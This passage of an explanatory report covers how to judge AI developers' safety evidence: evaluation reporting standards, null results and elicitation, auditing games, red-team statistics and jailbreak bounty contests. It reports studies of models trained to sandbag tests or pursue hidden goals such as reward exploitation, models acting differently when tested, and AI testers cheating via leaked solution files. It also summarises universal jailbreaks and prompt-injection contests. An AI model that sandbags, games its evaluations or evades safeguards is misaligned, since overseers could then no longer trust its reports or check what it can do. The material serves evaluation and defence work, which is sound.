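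A reader also needs to know how the developer ran the test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests that nothing had changed. In the version OpenAI used, the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. There, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so this was not concealment. It shows how a true result can mislead a reader who doesn't know that the test had run out of room. (Weak elicitation can hide even larger differences.)

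### Reasons for withholding detail, and a reporting standard

Developers have some good reasons to leave things out. A sample question about biological weapons may itself be hazardous. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. Some developers already share further details privately with government AI safety institutes, and testers may have little time before a release. Wan and colleagues suggest, less flatteringly, that the major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

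*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard meant to address these difficulties for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It has 28 criteria in six categories, covering the threat a test relates to, how the test works, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the outcome. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one.

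Reed and colleagues graded the three spring 2025 reports this way. They counted 23 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. Taken together, the tests in the three reports met 16 of these at least partly, including eight fully. None of the reports met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and stating what would falsify the conclusion. But the best-documented single test in the o3 report met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

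If a developer withholds a detail because it is sensitive, the standard allows a third party who has seen it to vouch for it instead. A developer can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done, or release one question from a private test and withhold the rest. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing even a redacted example, so readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for the kind of planning an attacker would need.

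Security is a much weaker reason for leaving out some of the other items, such as the number of test runs or the score at which a developer would have changed its verdict, because it is hard to see how anyone could use them to build a weapon. A judge can reasonably ask for those first, and if the developer refuses, the judge should ask why they need to be secret.

The current version of STREAM does not cover red-teaming or experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a task. A developer could still fill in all 28 items with made-up information, although this would include many more details that somebody might check. Any checklist can also become a form that people complete because they have to, as the Nimrod safety case did.

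### Documents that software writes

A standard list of headings also makes a document easier to generate automatically. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) breaks a model card into fields such as model type, training regime and results summary, each with an instruction for filling it in. A language model can follow instructions like these even if nobody has done the work the card describes.

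But automatic text can be at least as reliable as text written by developers. In the Hugging Face data, 639 cards had a section on environmental impact. AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that had also trained the models, wrote 542 of these sections from a template. A tool that runs the training is probably better placed to record the emissions than a developer who fills in the section from memory a month later.

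A safety case that a language model drafts from complete test logs may be sound, but one it drafts from a two-line prompt may look just as good. A judge therefore learns little by asking who wrote the text. It is more useful to pick a few numbers and ask for the file each one came from and the name of someone who can explain it.

Judges may also want a language model to read a safety case for them, particularly one that runs to hundreds of pages. A model is fine for finding contradictions or counting open hazards, which would have been enough to stop the Nimrod sign-off. Relying on it to decide whether the argument is convincing is risky, because the AI reviewers in the *BadScientist* experiment often accepted papers about research that nobody had done.

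### What makes a document harder to fake

Prose has become easy to produce, and a judge can't do much about that. But a judge can ask the developer to rewrite its vaguest sentences so that they commit it to something, as naming the twelve biologists did in the earlier example. The table gives more invented examples.

| Vague sentence | Version that costs more to fake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "Results remained below our level of concern." | "The model scored 31%. We set the limit at 40% on 1 February, because trained biologists score 42%." | Ask for the dated record of the limit, and rerun the test |
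| "We will pause if risks become unacceptable." | "If the score passes 40%, the head of security suspends access within 24 hours and tells the regulator." | Ask that person what they would do, and whether they have rehearsed it |
| "Some risks remain." | "Hazard 12 is open: the filter misses requests in Welsh. Its owner must fix it by 1 June." | Try a request in Welsh |

Specific claims help because a judge can spot-check them, just as product certifiers rerun a random sample of a developer's tests. If a document contains only general assurances, the judge has nothing to check, so a forger runs no risk of being caught.

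It also helps to ask for proof that people carry out an activity, as well as the document that describes it. *MASSC Issue 3* gives the example of a claim that aircrew have flown enough to stay in practice. The crews' logbooks support the claim only if they are accurate, so the safety case also needs evidence that supervisors check them every month. If an AI developer states that staff review every suspicious conversation within a day, the equivalent evidence is a timestamped log of those reviews.

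A stated condition of failure is useful only if the developer set it before seeing the result. Otherwise, the developer can run the test, get 31% and then announce a limit of 40%. Even a limit set in advance may be too generous, so the developer should justify it, for instance by comparing it with human experts' scores. Outsiders can rerun a public test once the model is available, as SecureBio did with o3, so a developer that reports a false score on one risks being caught.

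Unresolved hazards are the hardest of these to invent convincingly. To name a specific weakness, a developer normally has to have looked for it, and publishing it may be against the developer's interests. Anyone can write a generic disclaimer about any model. Among the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, 89% of the limitations sections contained one, such as a warning that the model is not intended for production. A forger could also invent a minor flaw to look candid, so the judge should check whether the list includes anything embarrassing or expensive to fix.

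The judge should also ask to see earlier versions of the list. BAE Systems recorded H73 as open, and the project team later rated it tolerable although the bay was no safer. For each hazard that has moved from open to acceptable, the developer should be able to say who changed the rating, when, and what they had learned or repaired in between.

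## Judging evaluation results that report no danger

Many of the most important claims in model cards and safety cases are null results, meaning that testers looked for a dangerous capability, a flaw or a successful attack and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the danger if it existed, which readers can't judge from the result alone.

### Why finding nothing proves little

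If testers report that a model broke into a secure computer system, a judge can check the transcript, and it hardly matters how careful the testers were. If they report that it failed to break in, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats this as a basic difference between most AI research, which sets out to show what a system can do, and safety research, which has to show what nobody can make it do.

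Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would have it. A test that finds the capability 90% of the time would miss 30 of those and pass the 700 harmless models, so 30 of the 730 models that pass, or 4%, would be dangerous. A test that finds it only 20% of the time would miss 240, so 240 of the 940 that pass, or 26%, would be dangerous.

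| Chance that the test finds the capability, if the model has it | Chance that the model has it after a null result |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 0% | 30% |

A null result from a test that detects danger only 20% of the time barely changes the judge's mind, though a positive result would settle the matter as long as the test never raises a false alarm.

Weak testing also saves a developer money while making the null result it wants more likely. Faking the evidence therefore costs less than producing it honestly, which is the opposite of what a separating signal requires. The developer doesn't have to lie, since it can accurately report a test that had little chance of finding anything.

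Outside checks on safety research seem to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' aims compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, audit or red-team study of its main claim, although with so few papers sampled, the share of alignment papers that do could be as high as 28%.

### How drug regulators handle the same problem

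The sponsor of a drug trial usually tries to show that a new drug works better than a placebo. In a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor instead tries to show that the new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. Success is a kind of null result, because the sponsor hopes to find no important difference.

Carelessness can help that sponsor, because if patients skip their pills, or doctors enrol people who don't have the disease or would have recovered anyway, the two drugs will look more alike than they are. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, notes that sponsors of these trials may have "a much weaker stimulus" to prevent such errors than sponsors who hope to show a difference.

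The guideline therefore calls for evidence of assay sensitivity, which is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Finding a difference demonstrates this ability. If the trial finds none, the sponsor must show that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and that its own trial closely followed their design and maintained high quality.

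For some conditions the historical evidence doesn't exist. Established drugs for depression and anxiety work, but they often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. If a new drug matches one of them, perhaps neither had any effect in that trial. A sponsor can get round this by adding a placebo group. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was evidently able to detect a difference. (A later draft guideline from the EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, still tells sponsors to follow E10.)

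AI testers can do something similar by first trying their test on a model already known to be dangerous. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, took a related precaution when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. It checked its set-up for errors by reproducing the developer's own score on a science test.

Some sloppiness, such as imprecise measurement, hurts the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial. It widens the confidence interval, and the sponsor succeeds only if the interval excludes a difference as large as the margin. An AI regulator could similarly require the upper end of the interval, not just the score, to fall below the danger limit. A model that fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. If it fails all 100 of 100 attempts, the upper limit is 3%. This requirement would stop a developer from benefiting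 from a tiny test, but it would not catch a test that leaves the model without the tools it needs, because the model would keep failing however many attempts it made.

### What stronger testing has uncovered

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to perform as well as it can. They might reword the instructions, give the model better tools, let it work for longer or train it on examples. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

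In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much one part of elicitation matters. They gave six models far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than published evaluations typically allow, and let each model submit answers repeatedly. The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical published budget and the larger one.

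| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
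| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models. In half of the runs, the models learned whether each answer was right, and this feedback produced part of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone trying to break into a computer gets such feedback automatically, but someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may wait weeks for it.

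The results of hacking tests depend heavily on the token budget. One of AISI's tests is a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. According to AISI, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens. Even AISI may not have found the limit, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on a set of 71 shorter tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

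These comparisons show how large the error could be. The invented developer's model in the last section scored 31% on a test with a limit of 40%, so a gain of 12 points would take it over the limit. But the comparisons are with typical budgets in published tests, so they don't show that any particular developer tested its model too weakly to detect danger.

Developers don't seem to misreport ordinary test scores often. Epoch AI, a research group, ran GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, on models released between 2023 and 2025, and most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. But developers want high scores on GPQA, which gives them a reason to test thoroughly, and outsiders can rerun it. Developers want low scores on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the questions are often secret.

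Danger tests can also overestimate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate it.

### What to ask about elicitation

A judge can check whether a larger budget would have changed the result by asking for the scores at half and full budget. McFadyen and colleagues divide the difference between the two scores by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.3, to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in budget if the trend continues. They treat a gain of less than one point as levelling off. If the invented developer's model scored 28% at half the budget and 31% at the full budget, the expected gain is about 10 points, so ten times the budget would take it to about 41%, just over the limit.

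The judge should also ask how many of the model's failures were refusals. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, and a user who gets past its safeguards may obtain the answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, tells testers to record whether safeguards were on and why. It also tells them to record every setting they tried and discarded, which guards against selective reporting.

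A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR, an independent evaluator, notes in its 2024 guidelines that active elicitation makes this harder. METR treats its published results on the length of tasks that models can complete as reasonable lower bounds, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its scores. A judge could reasonably treat most null results as lower bounds too.

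Some developers already admit the limits of their elicitation. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, would add only a small risk. But it warned that the results were noisy and listed reasons it might not have brought out the model's full abilities, including small training sets and basic tools. Listing these limits is more useful than giving only the conclusion, because a judge can ask an outside tester to try again with better tools.

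### Scores that rise without safety work

Another problem is that a developer can get a better score on some safety tests just by building a more capable model, without doing any safety work.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in dozens of safety benchmarks and models. They first combined the results of 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. To do this, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures the differences between models. The score accounted for 71% of the variation in the test results. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their capability ranking, after reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer.

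| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
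| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability or the computing power used in training.

A high score on any of the first three benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of safety work, because a careless developer with a large enough model would probably get one too. On the benchmarks at the other end of the table, more capable models tend to score worse, so a good score from a highly capable model is more informative. But a model gets a good score on WMDP by failing to answer, which also happens when the testers don't try very hard.

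How testers calculate a score can matter as much as what the score is meant to measure. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU because it also rewards accuracy. Another measure, which isolates calibration, had a correlation of only 20%.

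Developers with more computing power may also do more safety work, so a high correlation in the study doesn't prove that capability alone raised the score. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is any good. The models in the study are also long out of date, and the correlations may have changed since.

Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. In its 2026 guidance, the International Network asked more generally that testers define exactly what they want to measure and keep other skills from distorting the result. A judge can get much of the benefit by asking for the model's scores before and after the safety work. Both scores then come from the same underlying model, so the developer can't present the benefits of a larger model as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues note that researchers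 have often dropped such comparisons when they were optional, so the judge should require one.

### Testing the testers with planted flaws

Even thorough testers can miss a danger, partly because models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The most direct way to measure how much testers miss is to deliberately plant problems in a model and see how many they find.

A planted flaw is a fault that someone deliberately puts into a model, with the judge's knowledge, to see whether the testers find it. The judge might ask an outside group to train a different flaw into each of several copies of a model and leave other copies clean. The testers then examine all the copies without knowing which are which. The share of flaws they find estimates the figure in the left-hand column of the first table, which the judge would otherwise have to guess.

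Researchers call an exercise like this an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to estimate the success rate reliably. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, which covers nearly all of the first table.

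AuditBench is a larger set of models with planted flaws. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools, and let it make ten guesses each time. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58%.

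Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaws into the models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 87% of the time on the easiest group. On the hardest group, it averaged 22% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Both groups contained the same 14 behaviours. If a judge initially put the chance of a flaw at 30%, a null result would lower it to 5% at the 87% success rate, but only to 25% at the 22% rate.

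The agent in AuditBench was told that every model had a flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to hide some of their abilities during tests. A second team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours trying to work out which two. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the flawed models and wrongly flagging all three clean ones. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

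The game has to include clean models because testers who report a flaw in every model will find every planted flaw. In the same game, training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full abilities of both flawed models. This training sometimes improved the clean models too, so it was better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it had been hiding something.

### How many flaws to plant

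Suppose that a judge plants ten flaws and that a weak team has a 20% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds nine or more is

10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8 + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000042,

or about four in a million. The table compares this with better teams and an easier pass mark.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Finds at least 7 of 10 | Finds at least 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.09% | 0.0004% |
| 50% | 17% | 1.1% |
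| 90% | 99% | 74% |

A pass mark of nine excludes the weak team but fails a very good team about a quarter of the time. A pass mark of seven is fairer to the good team but lets a mediocre one through 17% of the time. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 15, the good team passes 99% of the time and the mediocre one only 2%.

These figures assume that finding one flaw doesn't help a team find the next. If all ten flaws were planted in the same way, one trick might expose them all. A team with a 20% chance of knowing that trick would then have a 20% chance of finding all ten. The flaws should therefore differ in kind and in the training method used to plant them.

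The judge should also include an unlabelled copy of the real model. Otherwise, a developer could assign its best people to finding the planted flaws and hardly test the model it wants to release.

### Leaked answers and flaws that are too easy

A weak team has only a four in a million chance of passing by luck, so its easiest way to fake a pass is to get the list of planted flaws. Even a small chance of a leak would be far greater than that, so the secrecy of the list needs as much attention as the number of flaws. The people who plant the flaws should not report to the developer's testing team, and the judge should hold the list before testing starts.

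The judge also needs new flaws each time, because human testers can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues have published AuditBench's models and training data, so it is good for practice but unsuitable as a secret test. An AI tester may also cheat. The International Network warns that models sometimes search for answers online or find solution files left in the testing environment. It recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it and scanning transcripts for cheating.

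Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one specific flaw changes a small part of its internal workings, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually in ordinary training. But the flawed models in Taylor and colleagues' game may have been harder to catch than models that develop the same fault by accident, because their makers were trying to defeat the testers.

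The judge could reduce this uncertainty by also using flaws that nobody planted. Developers sometimes discover a serious fault in a model only after testing it, and they may still have the faulty version. The judge could give such versions to testers who haven't heard about the faults. If the testers find eight of the ten planted flaws but miss most of the natural ones, the judge should use the lower rate to decide how much a null result on the new model is worth.

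## Judging red-team results

Unlike an ordinary test, which puts the same questions to every system, a red team chooses its own attacks, so its result depends on who the attackers were and how much they wanted to succeed. If they report that they failed, that alone doesn't show whether the system was hard to break or the attackers were weak.

### What a red-team report contains

A full report covers who attacked the system, how long they spent, what access they had, what they stood to gain, what they found, and whether anyone attacked it again after repairs.

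The first four are easy to invent if the report gives only totals. Total hours are harder to fake if they come from usage logs that a judge can inspect. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. The paper estimates from logs that the attackers spent 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417), but warns that this might be too high because the estimate was calibrated on what participants reported. Of the 405 people invited, it counts 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers also told the attackers how the system was built. A judge can ask any developer for the same details.

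Findings are harder to invent when outsiders can check them. If a report lists 40 successful attacks with dates, a judge can pick five and ask an outsider to repeat them on the version originally tested. If an attack is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to the judge in private, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the write-up so that nobody can change it later without detection.

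If an old attack fails after a repair, that shows only that the developer has blocked that attack. In a proper retest, attackers also study the repair and look for a way around it.

### Why counting failed attacks proves little

If 300 attempts to break a system all fail, the judge can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

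The rule assumes that attempts are independent and that future attempts will be like past ones, but neither is true of attackers who learn. If a thief tries the 1,000 codes of a padlock in order and the first 300 fail, the rule puts the success rate below 1%. But the thief is certain to open the lock within another 700 tries, and can then open it every time.

Something similar happened when Anthropic put a version of its classifiers online for a week in February 2025 and challenged the public to break it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. For five days nobody got through all eight levels, each a forbidden question. If 200,000 of the chats took place in those five days, the rule of three would have put the success rate below 0.0015% per chat. Four participants then got through in the last two days. One of them had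 a universal jailbreak, a single way past the safeguards that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in an area. For someone who has one, the success rate is close to 100%.

Counting attackers makes more sense than counting attempts. None of the 183 active people in the earlier test found a universal jailbreak so, by the rule, fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would find one with similar effort. That is much less reassuring, since 1,000 such people could include 16 who would succeed. Even this limit doesn't cover attackers with more skill, time or computing power. In 2025, researchers using more thorough attacks broke most of the published defences they tested, although the developers had reported failure rates near zero.

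A judge should also ask how long the first successful attack took. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's system. An attack counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 high-risk attacks on the older design in 695,000 queries. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. On the newest version, attackers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries, after 30 hours, and it did not work on all eight questions.

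The rate of high-risk attacks per query fell by almost three quarters. But at the old rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 such attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new version may well be stronger, but these counts are too small to establish it on their own.

### In-house teams and contracted experts

In-house red teams can start before release, and they know the system better than any outsider. They can also test many products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on the work of Microsoft's own team on more than 100. But an in-house team reports to the company whose product it attacks, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did any work. The judge could ask for the team's bug reports and the changes that followed, since a fake would have to match the dates in the company's software records.

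Contracted experts have reputations to protect, and a judge can phone them. But the developer still chooses them, pays many of them and decides how long they get. It can also report their work together with its own without separating the two. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with classifiers to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes "thousands of hours in total" of red-teaming by the US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. Those hours are strong evidence if AISI did most of them, but much weaker if Anthropic's staff did. A judge could look for a breakdown in the model card, where Anthropic reports on internal and external red-teaming.

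Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because of a report that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The finding did not contradict the earlier claim of "no universal jailbreak", which did not cover narrower jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at launch that those were likely.

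Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so CAISI's tests matter more, provided its staff looked for new attacks. A judge should ask CAISI directly, because this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

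### Open contests with prizes

In an open contest, the developer has much less say over who attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of one of the largest, held in March and April 2025 on the security company Gray Swan's platform and sponsored by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contestants tried to make AI agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which model they were attacking. Software judged the entries first, and contestants could appeal to human experts at AISI.

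*APort Vault* (2026) describes a much smaller contest that offered $5,000 to anyone who could get an AI payment agent to make a forbidden transfer at the contest's hardest level. The table compares these two contests with Anthropic's.

| Contest | Attackers | Effort | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by invitation | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in total | No universal jailbreak |
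| Anthropic, public | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $30,000 offered; $55,000 paid | Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Gray Swan and AISI | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | More than 62,000 successes |
| APort Vault, hardest level | Not reported by level | 853 attacks | $5,000 | Prize unclaimed |

Every model in the Gray Swan contest failed repeatedly, so no developer could claim that its model passed. The contest still helped compare models, because some failed much less often than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. Most of those models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to the versions people normally use.

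### What an unclaimed prize shows

An outsider who breaks a system in a well-run contest can win money and a reputation by proving it. If the developer refuses to pay, the outsider could show the attack to a journalist or a regulator. To falsely claim that nobody won the prize, the developer would therefore have to keep every successful attacker quiet, and it may not know who they are.

In the units of the earlier example, suppose approval is worth 100 and a contest costs 10 to run. If attackers break the system, the developer pays a prize of 20 and doesn't get approval. Skilled attackers have a 5% chance of breaking the competent developer's system and a 90% chance of breaking the incompetent one's. On average the competent developer gains 84 and the incompetent one loses 18, so only the competent one would hold the contest. But if the attackers are so weak that they have only a 20% chance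 of breaking the incompetent developer's system, that developer gains 66 on average and would hold one too.

The easiest way to fake this evidence is therefore to run a real contest that capable people can't win or don't bother to enter. Small prizes can keep them away. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. An expert who normally charges $150 an hour would give up $15,000 of work to find it, which was the entire top prize in Anthropic's first contest. With a one in five chance of success, the prize would have to be $75,000 to be worth the expert's time. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a later bounty, and OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000. That is still less than a third of the $172,000 that OpenAI pays for the most serious ordinary security flaws, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty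 payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Some people attack for fun or prestige, though, and Anthropic's public challenge ran for two days before it offered any money.

Narrow rules also weaken the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) accepted only approved applicants and covered the model in a single product. To win the full reward, an attacker had to find one prompt that got answers to all five questions. If nobody had won, a reader would have learned little about attackers who use several prompts or a different product. The programmer Simon Willison similarly objected to the rules of Anthropic's first contest, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. In nine reports from that contest, attackers got at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and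 colleagues defend the strict rule on the grounds that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with nearly every step. That reasoning makes sense for weapons, but not for harms that take only one answer.

The judge should also ask how often the system refuses harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything can't be broken but is useless. The version in Anthropic's first contest would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The newest version that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05%, so its result is much better evidence about a product that people could use.

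Turnout also matters. APort Vault ran from March to August 2026, but almost 98% of the attacks, counting all levels, came in a single week. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because the work has become more technical. Gray Swan's latest contest, in October 2026, offered $300,000. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions that Beam, a model from one of the sponsors, is taking part, but entering a contest is not evidence of safety until the results are out.

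Even a good contest can miss vulnerabilities. Attackers in Anthropic's bounty sent 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Judges should therefore ask whether anyone has broken the system outside the contest and, if so, whether those experts have tried the current version.

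### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent red-teaming exercises and research and found it unclear what the term meant or what role the practice could play in regulation. They thought it could be valuable, but argued that treating it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming is only a small part of what is needed and that AI red teams focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

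Microsoft's team acknowledged such doubts and replied with case studies. It argued that red-teaming goes beyond standard tests because it imitates real attacks on whole products. Anthropic's first contest supports this. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak had in fact exposed a mistake in how Anthropic connected the classifiers to the model, which a test of the classifiers alone would probably have missed.

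Critics can fairly say that red-teaming is for show when a model card mentions a red team but gives no findings. That criticism is much less convincing when applied to the 2025 Gray Swan contest, where sponsors helped pay for strangers to break the sponsors' own models in public.

Reporting standards don't yet help much in distinguishing the two. STREAM leaves out red-teaming, and the International Network's 2026 guidance is about automated evaluations. A red team could still usefully keep the same records.

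In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. Amazon's finding might well have got a 0, since weaker models could do the same, yet the government restricted the model because of it. A judge should ask to see the finding as well as its rating.

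## Checking raw records with methods from clinical trial fraud

A red-team report, like most test results, is harder to invent when a judge can inspect the raw records behind it, such as usage logs. Raw records are the individual-level data behind a summary, such as each patient's row in a medical trial's spreadsheet or the transcripts and logs of each run in an AI evaluation. Medical journals have been checking raw records for fraud for years, and their experience is probably the best guide to what a judge of AI evaluations can expect to find.

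### What one journal found in its spreadsheets

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and one of the journal's editors, had patient-level spreadsheets for 153 of them.

| | Trials | False data found | Fatally flawed |
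|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient-level data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

"False data" included copied figures, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought a journal would have retracted it because of its false data.

The two groups differed from the start. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something about a trial looked suspicious. Only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets date from that period. The other 137 came later, when the journal routinely asked for spreadsheets from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. Carlisle's figures imply that he found false data in 8 of the first 16 (50%) and 59 of the later 137 (43%), so his early suspicions explain little of the difference.

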